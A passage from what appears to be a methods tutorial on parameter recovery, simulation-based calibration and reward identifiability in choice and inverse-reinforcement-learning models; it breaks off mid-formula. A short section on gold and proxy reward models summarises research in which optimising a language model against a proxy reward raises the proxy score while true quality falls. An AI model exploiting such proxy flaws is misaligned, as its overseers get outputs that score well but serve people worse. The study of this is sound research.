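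The researcher can correct for the spread because the check measures the error. Subtracting the error variance from the variance of the unshrunken fitted values leaves 0.56² − 0.5², or about 0.25². With this value, the formula gives 0.45. The correction works only if the errors are about the same size for everyone and unrelated to the true values.

The same arithmetic helps interpret published scores. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* reports a correlation of 0.99 for its compression parameter, with generating values drawn evenly from almost 0 to 0.2 and 250 trials per synthetic person. If the errors were independent, their SD was about 0.008. That is small enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.15 easily, but in a group whose true values had an SD of 0.01, the correlation would be only about 0.77.

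A low correlation r between true and recovered values matters most when researchers relate the estimates to another variable. If the estimation errors are independent, the expected correlation with that variable is the true correlation multiplied by r. For example, if the true weight on money correlates at 0.4 with income and r is 0.45, the expected correlation between the estimated weight and income is 0.18. Detecting a correlation of 0.18 with 80 percent power takes about 240 people, compared with about 47 for a correlation of 0.4.

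Researchers can design the check around how they plan to use the parameters. *Depressive symptoms are associated with blunted reward learning in social contexts* made one parameter at a time correlate with an invented depression score, simulated 100 people, refitted the model to their data, and repeated this 100 times for each parameter. The correlation was present after refitting in every data set. It appeared in the wrong parameter in fewer than 10 percent of cases, except for two parameters in a condition that was not the main interest. For a study of depression, these two rates are more informative than the average recovery correlation of 0.73, which the paper also reports.

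### Cut-offs for good recovery

Some papers grade recovery by correlation. *Improving parameter recovery for conflict drift-diffusion models* uses the scale of White and colleagues, which calls a correlation below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 fair, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, a tutorial on a model of choices and response times, cites the upper two cut-offs and calls recovery excellent in an example with ten participants. With ten independent pairs, a correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.98.

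Other authors use their own labels. The depression study describes its 0.73 as "very good", though it counts as fair on the scale. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* describes parameters with correlations from 0.70 to 0.89 as "well recovered". Zhou, Lindström and colleagues (2025), in *Learning reduces ingroup bias more with perceived losses than gains across cultures*, report "good recovery over a wide parameter space" for correlations above 0.88. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* describes values from 0.83 to 0.99 as highly recoverable.

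No cut-off of this type can hold for every study, because the procedure with an error SD of 0.5 can rate anywhere from poor to excellent depending on which generating values the researcher picks. The scale is useful for comparing procedures on the same synthetic people, as the conflict-model study does, but it can't show whether a parameter is recovered well enough for a new purpose.

A researcher also cannot rely on a recovery score from an earlier paper just because it used the same model. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, tested 11 models of choices between smaller payments soon and larger payments later, using the designs of three experiments. Recovery ranged from excellent to very poor across the models and also depended on the design. When the same real people answered different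 sets of questions, the two estimates of a parameter were generally weakly correlated.

A better standard is how often the estimate would lead to the right decision. If a transport planner will build a road when saving ten minutes is worth more than £2, the score is how often the refitted value falls on the same side of £2 as the true value.

### Scoring a whole posterior distribution

A Bayesian fit returns a posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data and gives a probability for every range of parameter values. Programs usually represent it with many random draws. Checking the posterior against the true value from a single simulation is unreliable, because a correct 95 percent interval will miss the true value 5 percent of the time, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes. A faulty program whose posteriors are much too wide can even look better than a correct one, because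 its intervals will nearly always contain the true value.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a test that uses many generating values and the whole posterior:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that value.
3. Fit the model and take L independent draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws lie below the generating value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
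5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Suppose the prior for the traveler's log-odds on the pound is a bell curve with a mean of 1 and an SD of 1. The computer draws 0.4 from it, simulates 50 choices using that value, and takes 99 draws from the posterior. If 12 of those draws are below 0.4, the rank is 12.

If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely. Steps 1 and 2 produce a parameter value and a data set. Each such pair would be just as probable if the data were drawn first and the parameter value were then drawn from the posterior for those data. Given the data, the generating value is therefore one more draw from the posterior. The generating value and the 99 computed draws are 100 independent draws from the same distribution, so the generating value has a 1 in 100 chance of having each rank.

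The shape of the histogram helps to diagnose a fault:

- A hump in the middle means that the computed posteriors are too wide on average, so the generating value rarely lands near their edges.
- A U shape means that they are too narrow, so the generating value often falls outside most of the draws.
- Too many high ranks mean that the draws are too low, and too many low ranks mean that they are too high.
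- Spikes at both ends can come from draws that resemble their neighbors, a common feature of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard method of sampling from a posterior. Keeping only every tenth draw, say, may remove them.

Chance makes any histogram uneven, so Talts and colleagues add a band that should contain 99 percent of the bars. They suggest about 20 simulations per bar. With 1,000 simulations and 50 bars, the band runs from roughly 9 to 32 ranks per bar, which is wide enough to hide a small fault. In their example of HIV prevalence in Kenya, the histogram of 1,000 ranks looked fine, but a plot of the cumulative distribution showed slightly too many low ranks.

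The generating values must come from the prior that the fit uses. Talts and colleagues drew a regression weight from a normal distribution with an SD of 10 but fitted it with a prior whose SD was 1. The rank histogram was U-shaped even though the computation was accurate. Rosenbaum and colleagues drew β from a uniform distribution but fitted it with a gamma prior, so their check would fail for β in a similar way even if the code were correct.

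A program that ignores the data and always returns the prior also produces uniform ranks, because the generating value and the computed draws all come from the prior. The correlation between generating and refitted values would reveal this serious failure. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) proposes ranking the likelihood of the simulated data as well. The generating value usually fits the data simulated from it better than random draws from the prior do, so its likelihood would rank too high.

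### Calibration around the real data

Averaging over the prior can hide faults that affect only a small part of the parameter range or that cancel out across different parts. It can also flag problems at values that the real data have already ruled out. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts simulation-based calibration (SBC) from the posterior given the real data.

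The researcher fits the model to the traveler's 50 real choices about the pound and draws a value from the posterior, perhaps 0.9. The researcher then simulates 50 new choices from 0.9, fits the model to all 100 choices, and records the rank of 0.9 among the new posterior draws. The posterior from the real choices serves as the prior for the simulated ones, so the earlier argument applies and the ranks should again be uniform. The argument would not hold if the researcher fitted the model to the 50 simulated choices alone, as in an ordinary recovery check, because the original prior is wider than the posterior from which 0.9 was drawn.

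The difference showed up in a hierarchical model of 50 groups with five observations each. Säilynoja and colleagues wrote the model in two mathematically equivalent ways, and both versions passed 500 rounds of the original test over the prior. They then tested the model on two particular data sets. When the groups differed a lot and had little noise within them, the version that describes each group by its distance from the average had miscalibrated posteriors. When the groups differed little and had a lot of noise, the other version tended to overestimate how much they differed. The better version depended on the data, and the test over the prior couldn't have shown which one to use.

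Another example used the numbers of hares and lynxes that trappers caught between 1900 and 1920. This time the original test suggested a fault, and 250 rounds took 6.5 hours, partly because the prior allowed unrealistic populations that were hard to fit. When the test started from the real records instead, it ran 500 rounds in 2.5 hours and found no fault.

One objection to this version of the test is that the program being tested also supplies the posterior from which the generating values are drawn. Säilynoja and colleagues reply that a faulty program is very unlikely to make errors that stay consistent when more data arrive. That seems reasonable for most faults, but a program that ignores the data returns the prior both times, so its parameter ranks are uniform. The test therefore needs the likelihood ranks too.

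### Rewards without comparable weights

When the reward is a neural network, comparing weights is useless because exchanging two hidden units, together with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. The researcher instead has to compare the rewards that the generating and refitted networks assign to the same outcomes.

Raw rewards are still hard to compare, because choices depend on differences between rewards. If the generating network assigns three routes rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and the refitted one assigns them 5, 3 and 2, both predict the same choices. The researcher can instead compute the difference in reward for each pair of test options under both networks, then take the RMSE between the two sets of differences. If the fit leaves the scale of the rewards free, the researcher has to standardize that scale first. The share of pairs that both networks put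 in the same order is easier to interpret, but it gives a reversal between nearly equal options the same weight as one between options with very different rewards.

Sequential tasks allow further changes to the reward that leave the best behavior unchanged, such as paying a bonus on entering a state and taking it back on leaving. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance that ignores them, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first replaces each reward r(s, a, s′) with

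r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ · r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ · r(S, A, S′) ]

where E averages over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random from fixed distributions. Bonuses of this kind cancel out of the result. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Since it rests on a correlation, it ignores overall scale and depends on which transitions the researcher includes, so an easy set with large differences in reward can make a mediocre refit look close.

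Another approach scores the consequences of using the refitted reward. The researcher finds the best policy under the refitted reward and measures how much it loses under the generating reward:

regret = J(best policy for the generating reward) − J(best policy for the refitted reward)

Here J is the expected total reward that a policy earns under the generating reward. For the traveler, the generating weights made ten minutes worth £3, and one refit put them at about £4.20. An assistant that used the refit would choose wrongly only when the faster route costs between £3 and £4.20 extra, and it would then overpay by 60p on average. If extra costs are spread evenly from £0 to £10, the average loss is only about 7p a trip, although the estimated price of time is 40 percent too high. On a road network where every faster route costs between £3 and £4.20 extra, the average loss is 60p a trip. Regret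 is therefore informative only for the environments in which the researcher computes it, so a reward meant for new situations needs to be tested there.

### Gold reward models

Chatbot developers fit neural rewards to comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes what amounts to a recovery experiment on such rewards. The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, already fitted to human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the labels.

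"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" trains a proxy reward model on comparisons labeled by a gold reward model. It then optimizes a language model's answers against the proxy and scores them with the gold model. One way to optimize is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Searching for high proxy scores also finds answers that the proxy overrates, so average agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show how a proxy will perform under heavy optimization. Larger proxies and more training comparisons generally gave better gold scores.

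Unlike in an ordinary recovery check, the gold model in this experiment always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, which corresponds to an infinite β. People, however, often disagree about close pairs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) extended the setup by adding 25 percent label noise, but flipping a fixed share of labels at random makes errors as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones. Drawing each label from the softmax rule would match the choice model used to train the proxy, and would test whether there are enough comparisons to recover the size of reward differences as well as their order.

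*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the cycle of labeling, training and optimizing, and found that the gap between proxy and simulated true preferences tended to shrink over successive rounds, with smaller gains each time. Each new round adds comparisons of the answers that the optimized model now produces, which a single refit on the original design does not include.

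## What poor recovery shows about identifiability

If the code is correct and the search finds the best fit, a parameter estimate far from the value that generated the data usually means that the behavior contains too little information about the parameter. A parameter is structurally identifiable if different values of it imply different behavior, so that unlimited data would distinguish them. It is practically identifiable if the available data are enough to estimate it with useful precision. More data of the same kind can make a parameter practically identifiable only if it is already structurally identifiable.

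The traveler from the earlier sections, with log-odds of 3 for ten minutes and 1 for a pound, can show both failures. Fifty choices about time are too few to tell log-odds of 6 from log-odds of 8. This failure is practical, because in 10,000 choices a traveler with log-odds of 6 would take the slower route about 25 times and one with log-odds of 8 about 3 times.

The structural failure occurs when the researcher estimates β together with the weights. A traveler with a β of 1 and weights of 3 and 1 has log-odds of 3 and 1. A traveler with a β of 2 and weights of 1.5 and 0.5 has the same log-odds, so the researcher can't tell the two apart, no matter how many choices they observe.

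### How the two failures look in a plot

A recovery plot has generating values on the horizontal axis and refitted values on the vertical axis. A practical failure of identifiability gives a broad cloud around the diagonal. The cloud narrows slowly as the simulated task gets longer, and halving the scatter takes about four times as many choices.

When recovery fails for structural reasons, more data doesn't narrow the range of recovered values. In one synthetic record, the traveler chose the faster route 48 times out of 50 and the cheaper one 34 times out of 50. If β is fitted along with the weights, a β of 1 with weights of 3.18 and 0.75 gives a log-likelihood of −39.74, and so does a β of 2 with weights of 1.59 and 0.38. Searches with different starting points therefore return different answers. In a plot of refitted β against a refitted weight, those answers lie along a curve on which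 the product of the two is constant. A longer task reduces the scatter around this curve but doesn't shorten it.

Researchers can't always distinguish the two failures by simulation, because a trade-off that only millions of choices would resolve looks structural in any dataset of practical length. They can distinguish them with algebra instead, and the main trade-offs in reward models are simple enough to derive.

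### Scale and constants

The softmax rule uses the weights only in products with β. The same holds for an agent who plans ahead, as multiplying the soft Bellman equation by β makes plain:

β · Q(s, a) = β · r(s, a) + γ · E[ log Σ_a′ exp(β · Q(s′, a′)) ]

Doubling β and halving every reward leaves β · r unchanged, so β · Q and every choice probability also stay the same. This is true in any environment, so watching the traveler somewhere else doesn't help separate β from the rewards. The ratio of two reward weights also stays the same, so if value rises in proportion to money, ten minutes are worth £3 under either set of parameters.

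The problem gets worse if β can vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives each state its own β and notes that nothing in one person's data distinguishes the reward parameters from the reliability parameters. To get around this, he assumes that several people share the same reward.

Adding a constant c to the value of every option also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the softmax fraction by exp(β · c), which cancels. In an endless task, adding c to the reward at each step adds c / (1 − γ) to every Q, which again has no effect. But if the person can quit and quitting gives a known reward of zero, a higher c makes staying more attractive, so choices between staying and quitting carry information about c.

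### Rewards that shift between steps

Suppose a side road leads to a junction. Taking the side road has a reward of 0, and taking the driver's preferred exit from the junction has a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the side road followed by that exit is worth 0.9. A second reward function gives 1.8 for arriving at the junction and subtracts 2 from the reward for every exit. The preferred exit now has a reward of −1, but the side road followed by that exit is still worth 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. The choice among exits doesn't change either, because their rewards all fell by the same amount. The two reward functions therefore predict the same choices, even though the first describes a driver who likes the exit and the second describes one who enjoys the junction and dislikes leaving it.

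The general form of this change is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward with

r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the junction has a potential of 2 and every other state has 0. The added terms cancel in pairs along any path, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every action.

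Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom one record leaves. They assume that the researcher knows β, γ and the transition probabilities, and has watched for long enough to know the exact probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Then pick any number v(s) for every state. The reward

r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

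produces exactly the observed behavior, with v(s) as the value of being in state s. Counting gives the same answer. Five states with three actions each have 15 rewards, but the choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so they supply only 10 independent numbers. Five remain free, one per state.

The formula also works for any discount factor. Setting γ = 0 gives a reward under which the driver ignores the future and still behaves as observed. If every state and action can have its own reward, a single policy can't show whether the driver is patient.

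Models with a few weights usually rule out most of the alternative rewards, which are not weighted sums of their features. But if a model has one weight for arriving at the junction and another for leaving it, raising the first by 1.8 and lowering the second by 2 leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Discounting can make even a single weight impossible to identify. If every choice about time concerns ten minutes saved tomorrow, the log-odds are γ times the weight, so log-odds of 2.7 fit both a weight of 3 with γ = 0.9 and a weight of 4.5 with γ = 0.6. Some choices about ten minutes saved today would reveal the weight directly, and γ could then be calculated from the choices about tomorrow.

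### What a second environment can settle

Suppose the researcher also observes the driver under different transition probabilities, or observes someone with the same reward and β but a different known discount factor. Each record gives the reward in terms of its own unknown values v(s). Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action. In the example with five states, there are 15 equations and 10 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition in terms of shaping, as the requirement that no nontrivial potentials fit both environments at once.

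This result doesn't remove the trade-off between reward and β, since it assumes that β is known. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the driver instead receives the reward of 1.8 for arriving at the junction, whichever action led there, the shaping terms cancel under any transition probabilities. A different discount factor still distinguishes the two drivers. With γ = 0.5, taking the side road and then the preferred exit is worth 0.5 to the first driver and 1.3 to the second.

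*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for identifying the reward when the experts differ only in their discount factors. Roughly, their actions have to influence which states they end up in. If nothing a driver does affects the weather, her choices can't reveal how much she minds rain, and adding the choices of a less patient driver doesn't help.

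A deadline can make a reward identifiable without a second environment. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 theorem by Kim and colleagues about tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and have a reward that doesn't depend on time. On the last step, only the immediate reward and the known final payoff affect the choice. Earlier choices also depend on the future, so the change in behavior as the deadline approaches separates the immediate reward from the value of what comes later. If actions have deterministic results, the agent can stay in the starting state, and every state is at most d moves from the start, then d + 1 steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The method fails on a chessboard where every move is between a black square and a white one, because adding c to the reward for black squares and subtracting c/γ from the reward for white ones, where γ is the discount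 factor, would leave all choices unchanged.

The reward is also ambiguous when an action's result depends on chance. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that, for a given β, a softmax policy determines the reward only up to shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a side road is fast on half of all mornings. A driver who gets 3 from a fast trip and 0 from a slow one values the road at 1.5, and so does a driver who gets −1 from a fast trip and 4 from a slow one. If roadworks end and the road becomes fast on 80 percent of mornings, the first driver values it at 2.4 and the second at 0.

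Skalse and colleagues show that this problem is general. When the transition probabilities change, some reward will fit the old behavior perfectly and give any chosen average in the new environment. The example of the strange second driver suggests that common sense would exclude many such rewards. A model that attaches reward only to states and actions excludes all of them, but a neural network that scores results does not unless the researcher builds in that restriction.

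Two environments can satisfy the theorem and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose the researcher observes 200 choices about the side road when it is fast on 50 percent of mornings, and 200 more when it is fast on 52 percent. The difference in log-odds is then 0.02 times the difference between the rewards for fast and slow trips. If the true reward difference is 3, random error in the log-odds gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 13. The standard deviation falls to about 0.9 if the road is fast on 90 percent of mornings in the second environment instead of 52. Cao and colleagues likewise note that researchers always estimate policies and transitions with some error, so they need a system of equations that doesn't magnify it. A reward can therefore be structurally identifiable but still hard to estimate in practice, and a recovery check can measure how imprecise the estimate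 is.

Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. For example, an assistant that only has to find the driver's best route on the roads she already uses can ignore scale, constants and shaping. The regret described in the previous section would then be zero, even though the weights were recovered poorly.

### Learning rate and inverse temperature

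Models of learning have a trade-off that is nearly exact at first and then fades. Suppose that a person starts with both options at a value of 0, and that one option pays 1 every time she chooses it. If she learns at rate α, its value after n payments is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, and her log-odds of choosing it are

β · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

After one payment, the probability of choosing the paying option depends only on the product β · α. A learning rate of 0.1 with a β of 5 and a learning rate of 0.2 with a β of 2.5 both give 62 percent. After three payments the probabilities are 80 and 77 percent, and after ten they are 96 and 90 percent. The parameters are structurally identifiable because these probabilities differ, but the difference would be hard to detect in a task that stops or changes after a few payments.

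A weight on the reward cannot be estimated separately from the softmax parameter β. van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, point out that most learning models assume people value 100 points on the screen as exactly 100 points. If a person instead multiplies every reward by a weight w, all her learned values are also multiplied by w, and her choices depend only on β · w. (The paper prints the ratio of the two parameters, but substituting the scaled values into the softmax rule gives the product.) The learning rate remains identifiable whether the researcher fixes β or w.

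### How a check can pass falsely

A researcher may deal with a structural trade-off by adding a prior or penalty that favors one solution. Suppose a penalty selects β = 1 for the traveler. Fitting the model to her real choices then gives β = 1 and weights of 3 and 1. Simulating from that fit and refitting with the same penalty gives β = 1 every time, with weights close to 3 and 1. Recovery looks excellent, although the choices contributed nothing to the estimate of β.

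To expose the problem, the researcher has to move the generating values along the suspected trade-off, changing β and the weights together so that the log-odds stay the same. Apart from random error in the weights, the results are:

| Generating β | Generating weights | Refitted β | Refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 and 2 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
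| 4 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 | 3 and 1 |

In the recovery plot for β, the points form a horizontal line, which means the recovered value is the same whatever the true value is. The check that started from the fitted values tested only the point where this line crosses the diagonal, where the recovered and true values are equal.

Drawing β and the weights independently from wide ranges reveals the problem in β but can hide it in the weights. The refit returns β times the weight, which still correlates with the weight itself. If the logarithms of β and of a weight have equal standard deviations, the generating and refitted weights correlate at 0.71 on the log scale, even with unlimited data. If the logarithm of β has half the standard deviation, the correlation is 0.89, which counts as good on the scale in the previous section. Equally wide priors on the two logarithms can make the failure even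 harder to detect. The fit then splits the product evenly, and both β and the weight recover with a correlation of 0.71, although the data determine only their product.

The same test works for approximate trade-offs. For the learning model, the researcher could simulate people with different learning rates and β values that always multiply to 0.5, then check whether the refitted parameters distinguish them.

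A researcher can check for the same problem without simulation by plotting a likelihood profile. The researcher fixes one parameter at a series of values, finds the best fit for all the others at each one, and plots the resulting log-likelihoods. For β, the traveler's profile is a flat line at −39.74, which indicates a structural failure. With β fixed at 1, the profile for the weight on time peaks at 3.18. The usual 95 percent interval contains the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, which here is about 2 to 5. If the traveler had taken the faster route all 50 times, the interval would start at about 3.2 and have no upper end. That would be a practical failure, which more choices could fix.

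A profile takes much less computation than thousands of refits and needs only the real data. The researcher must leave out the prior or penalty, because otherwise the profile for β will peak at 1 for the same reason that the refits return 1. The profile also doesn't measure the average error of the estimates, which still requires simulation.

### Comparing people on a fixed scale

Setting β to 1 is only a choice of units for one traveler, but for two it assumes that they differ only in their weights. Suppose both have weights of 3 and 1, but the second is more attentive and has a β of 2. If the researcher fixes β at 1, the second traveler appears to have weights of 6 and 2, as if she cared twice as much about both time and money. If the researcher fixes the weight on money at 1 instead, the whole difference appears in β. Both methods give the same estimate of how much each traveler would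 pay to save ten minutes, so the researcher can compare the two on that.

van Maanen and Miletić simulated the consequences for studies of individual differences. Their 20 synthetic participants each judged 200 times whether a faint signal was present, and an outside factor was related to how much evidence each one required before saying yes. When the fit fixed the amount of noise, the factor correlated strongly with the required evidence, as it should. When the fit fixed the strength of the signal instead, the factor correlated most strongly with the noise.

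Conclusions from real data were just as sensitive to the choice of constraint. van Maanen and Miletić reanalyzed an experiment on how people's fast decisions relate to their ability to judge time. Under one constraint, precise timers appeared to wait for more evidence before answering, and under another they appeared to gather evidence for the wrong answer more slowly. Both versions of the model fit equally well, so goodness of fit gave no reason to prefer either. The two accounts don't contradict each other as long as each parameter is stated with its unit, such as "evidence required per unit of noise".

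They suggest a hierarchical fit that fixes only the group average of the scaling parameter and lets individuals vary around it. For the travelers, such a fit could detect that some people have high log-odds for both time and money. If its prior treats the two weights as independent, the fit will assign the shared part to β. This may be sensible, but it depends on assuming independence, because people who care a lot about both time and money would produce the same pattern.

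### When more trials help

When the failure is practical, the researcher wants to know how long the task has to be. In *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems*, Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues (2022) studied a game with four slot machines whose average payouts drift from trial to trial. Their simulated players tracked an estimate of each machine's payout and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each player had a bonus for exploring uncertain machines, a tendency to repeat the previous choice (perseveration), and a β. The researchers simulated 64 players at each of several task lengths and correlated the generating parameter values with the refitted ones.

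| Trials | β | Exploration bonus | Perseveration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Danwitz and colleagues report that correlations rose from around 0.8 with 100 trials to around 0.93 with 300, though the correlation for β dipped to 0.88 at 250 trials. With 64 players, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.94, so a dip of that size could easily be chance.

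The pattern fits a practical problem. If the errors are independent, the correlations, averaged over the three parameters, imply that the error SD fell from about 61 percent of the SD of the true values at 100 trials to about 40 percent at 300. If the error SD had shrunk in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, it would have fallen to about 35 percent.

The game separates the parameters because its payouts vary so much. Players with a high β tend to repeat a choice after a large payout but not after a small one, whereas players with strong perseveration repeat it after both. If the game always paid well, these players would be much harder to tell apart.

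Adding trials can also tire players, and Danwitz and colleagues note that mental fatigue can increase perseveration, which is one of the quantities the game is meant to measure. Simulated players don't tire, so the longer task will always look better in the check.

These results also depend on the players having correct values for how payouts drift and vary. Danwitz and colleagues gave every synthetic player those values and fixed them in the refits, but real players may well have mistaken ideas about the machines. When they tried to estimate the values as well, the fits with several players didn't converge, and they expect that recovery of the other parameters would suffer.

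### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Beliefs trade off with rewards much as β does. If a side road is worth 1.5 to a driver, she may value a guaranteed saving of ten minutes at 3 and believe the road is fast half the time, or value the saving at 6 and believe the road is fast a quarter of the time. Inverse rational control is a method for estimating both beliefs and rewards. It assumes that the agent plans well given its own beliefs, which may be false, and searches for the beliefs and rewards that make its behavior most probable.

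*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) describes a test on a foraging task. A simulated animal moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. Colored lights give ambiguous hints about whether a box contains food, and the animal has to press a button to find out. Food has a reward of 1, which fixes the scale. Each step of travel subtracts 0.2 and each button press subtracts 0.3. The animal also has false beliefs. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal believes these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.

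Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps of behavior to estimate the animal's costs and its beliefs about both boxes and the lights. They report that the estimates matched the true parameters well, but they show this in a figure for one typical data set and give no recovery scores. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the simulated one did, and a higher estimated cost of pressing the button offset these errors.

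Wu and colleagues then simulated a second animal from the estimates. It chose actions about as often as the first, spent similar amounts of time at each place, and waited similar times between presses. They present this agreement as support for the method, but a trade-off between beliefs and costs would also produce it, because different combinations of the two would give similar behavior. Refitting many synthetic animals and correlating the errors in the beliefs with the errors in the button cost would show how strong the trade-off is. Wu and colleagues expect the errors to shrink with more data, which would make this a failure of practical rather than structural identifiability.

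Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to a task in which an agent steers through a virtual world to the place where a "firefly" briefly flashed. In the simple version, the agent can only move left or right along a line, or stop. The researchers recovered parameters for how far the agent believes each action moves it and how much random error it expects in its motion. Almost all of the true values fell within the 95 percent intervals. In the full version, the agent moves in a plane with continuous controls and has separate parameters for forward movement and turning. Daptardar and colleagues report that recovery was again as precise as the limited data allowed.

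All the parameters Daptardar and colleagues name in these tests describe beliefs about movement, not reward weights. The firefly results are therefore good evidence that the method can recover beliefs, but they don't test whether it can separate beliefs from rewards. The researchers say that inferring both together is ill-posed in general, but that a sufficiently constrained model can do it. In the driver's case, one constraint would be enough. A few choices about a road she knows is always faster would reveal the weight she puts on time, and we could then infer her belief about the side road.

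### Changing the design or the model

The most direct remedy for a trade-off is to add choices that the competing explanations predict differently. The traveler's choices about money all concern one pound. Suppose the value of saving m pounds is w · mᵃ, so that each further pound matters less if a is below 1. One to any power is one, so her choices contain no information about a. But the value of ten minutes in pounds depends on a. If ten minutes have a weight of 3 and w = 1, they are worth £3 when a = 1 and £9 when a = 0.5.

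A few choices about a faster route that costs £5 more would help a great deal in estimating a, because the traveler would take that route 12 percent of the time if a = 1 and 68 percent of the time if a = 0.5. A recovery check before the study would have exposed the flaw if the researcher had let a vary in the simulations.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes an agent. If the learner can set the transition probabilities freely, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the reward as far as behavior allows. Researchers usually have to pick from a fixed list, and then choosing the most informative environment at each step works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

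Other kinds of data can also help identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short pieces of behavior, including single steps and doing nothing. If the comparisons follow a softmax rule with a known β, unlimited data determine the reward for every step that can occur, with no ambiguity from shaping or added constants. Comparisons without noise would reveal less, because a person who always picks the better piece never shows how much better it is.

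Another remedy is to remove a parameter or fix its value, as Kurtenbach and colleagues did with the learning rate. The remaining parameters will usually recover better, but their estimates may reflect behavior that the missing one described. Danwitz and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work on the slot-machine game. When the model had no parameter for perseveration, people who simply repeated their choices appeared to be avoiding uncertain machines, and their estimated exploration bonuses were lower. A recovery check on the smaller model can't reveal this problem, because its synthetic players don't perseverate.

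Researchers can also change how the model describes errors. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, found strong correlations between value parameters and choice-rule parameters in prominent models of risky choice, categorization and memory. In their simulations, these correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups and associations with other variables. Using a constant error rate or letting the parameters vary randomly reduced the problem. For the traveler, however, a constant error rate would discard useful information. If she takes the worse route 5 percent of the time whatever is at stake, her choices between routes that differ only by ten minutes show that she values time but not how much.

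People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so the reaction time on each trial adds information, beyond the choice itself, about how much the options differ in value. In 2019, Ian Ballard and Samuel McClure proposed fitting reaction times together with choices, and found that this improved the recovery of learning rates.

Reaction times could even separate the two travelers from the start of this section. In a simple diffusion model, evidence for one route or the other builds up at a rate set by the difference in value, and the traveler chooses when it reaches a threshold. The log-odds are proportional to the rate times the threshold, so the threshold acts as β. A traveler with half the weights and twice the threshold makes the same choices, but the model predicts that she takes four times as long to decide. The researcher still has to fix the amount of noise in the evidence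 and, to compare people, assume that it is the same for everyone.

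## What recovery shows about estimator bias and noise

Even when the data identify a parameter, its estimate will have some error. The refits in a recovery check show how large that error usually is and whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. Estimator bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of the estimates around their average. Averaging over more people reduces the noise but not the bias.

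### The bootstrap formulas

A researcher would like to know how far the fitted value θ̂ lies from the true value. The parametric bootstrap substitutes a comparison that a computer can make, which is how far refits lie from θ̂ when θ̂ itself generated the data. If there are B refits θ̂*₁ to θ̂*_B with mean θ̄*, then

estimated bias = θ̄* − θ̂

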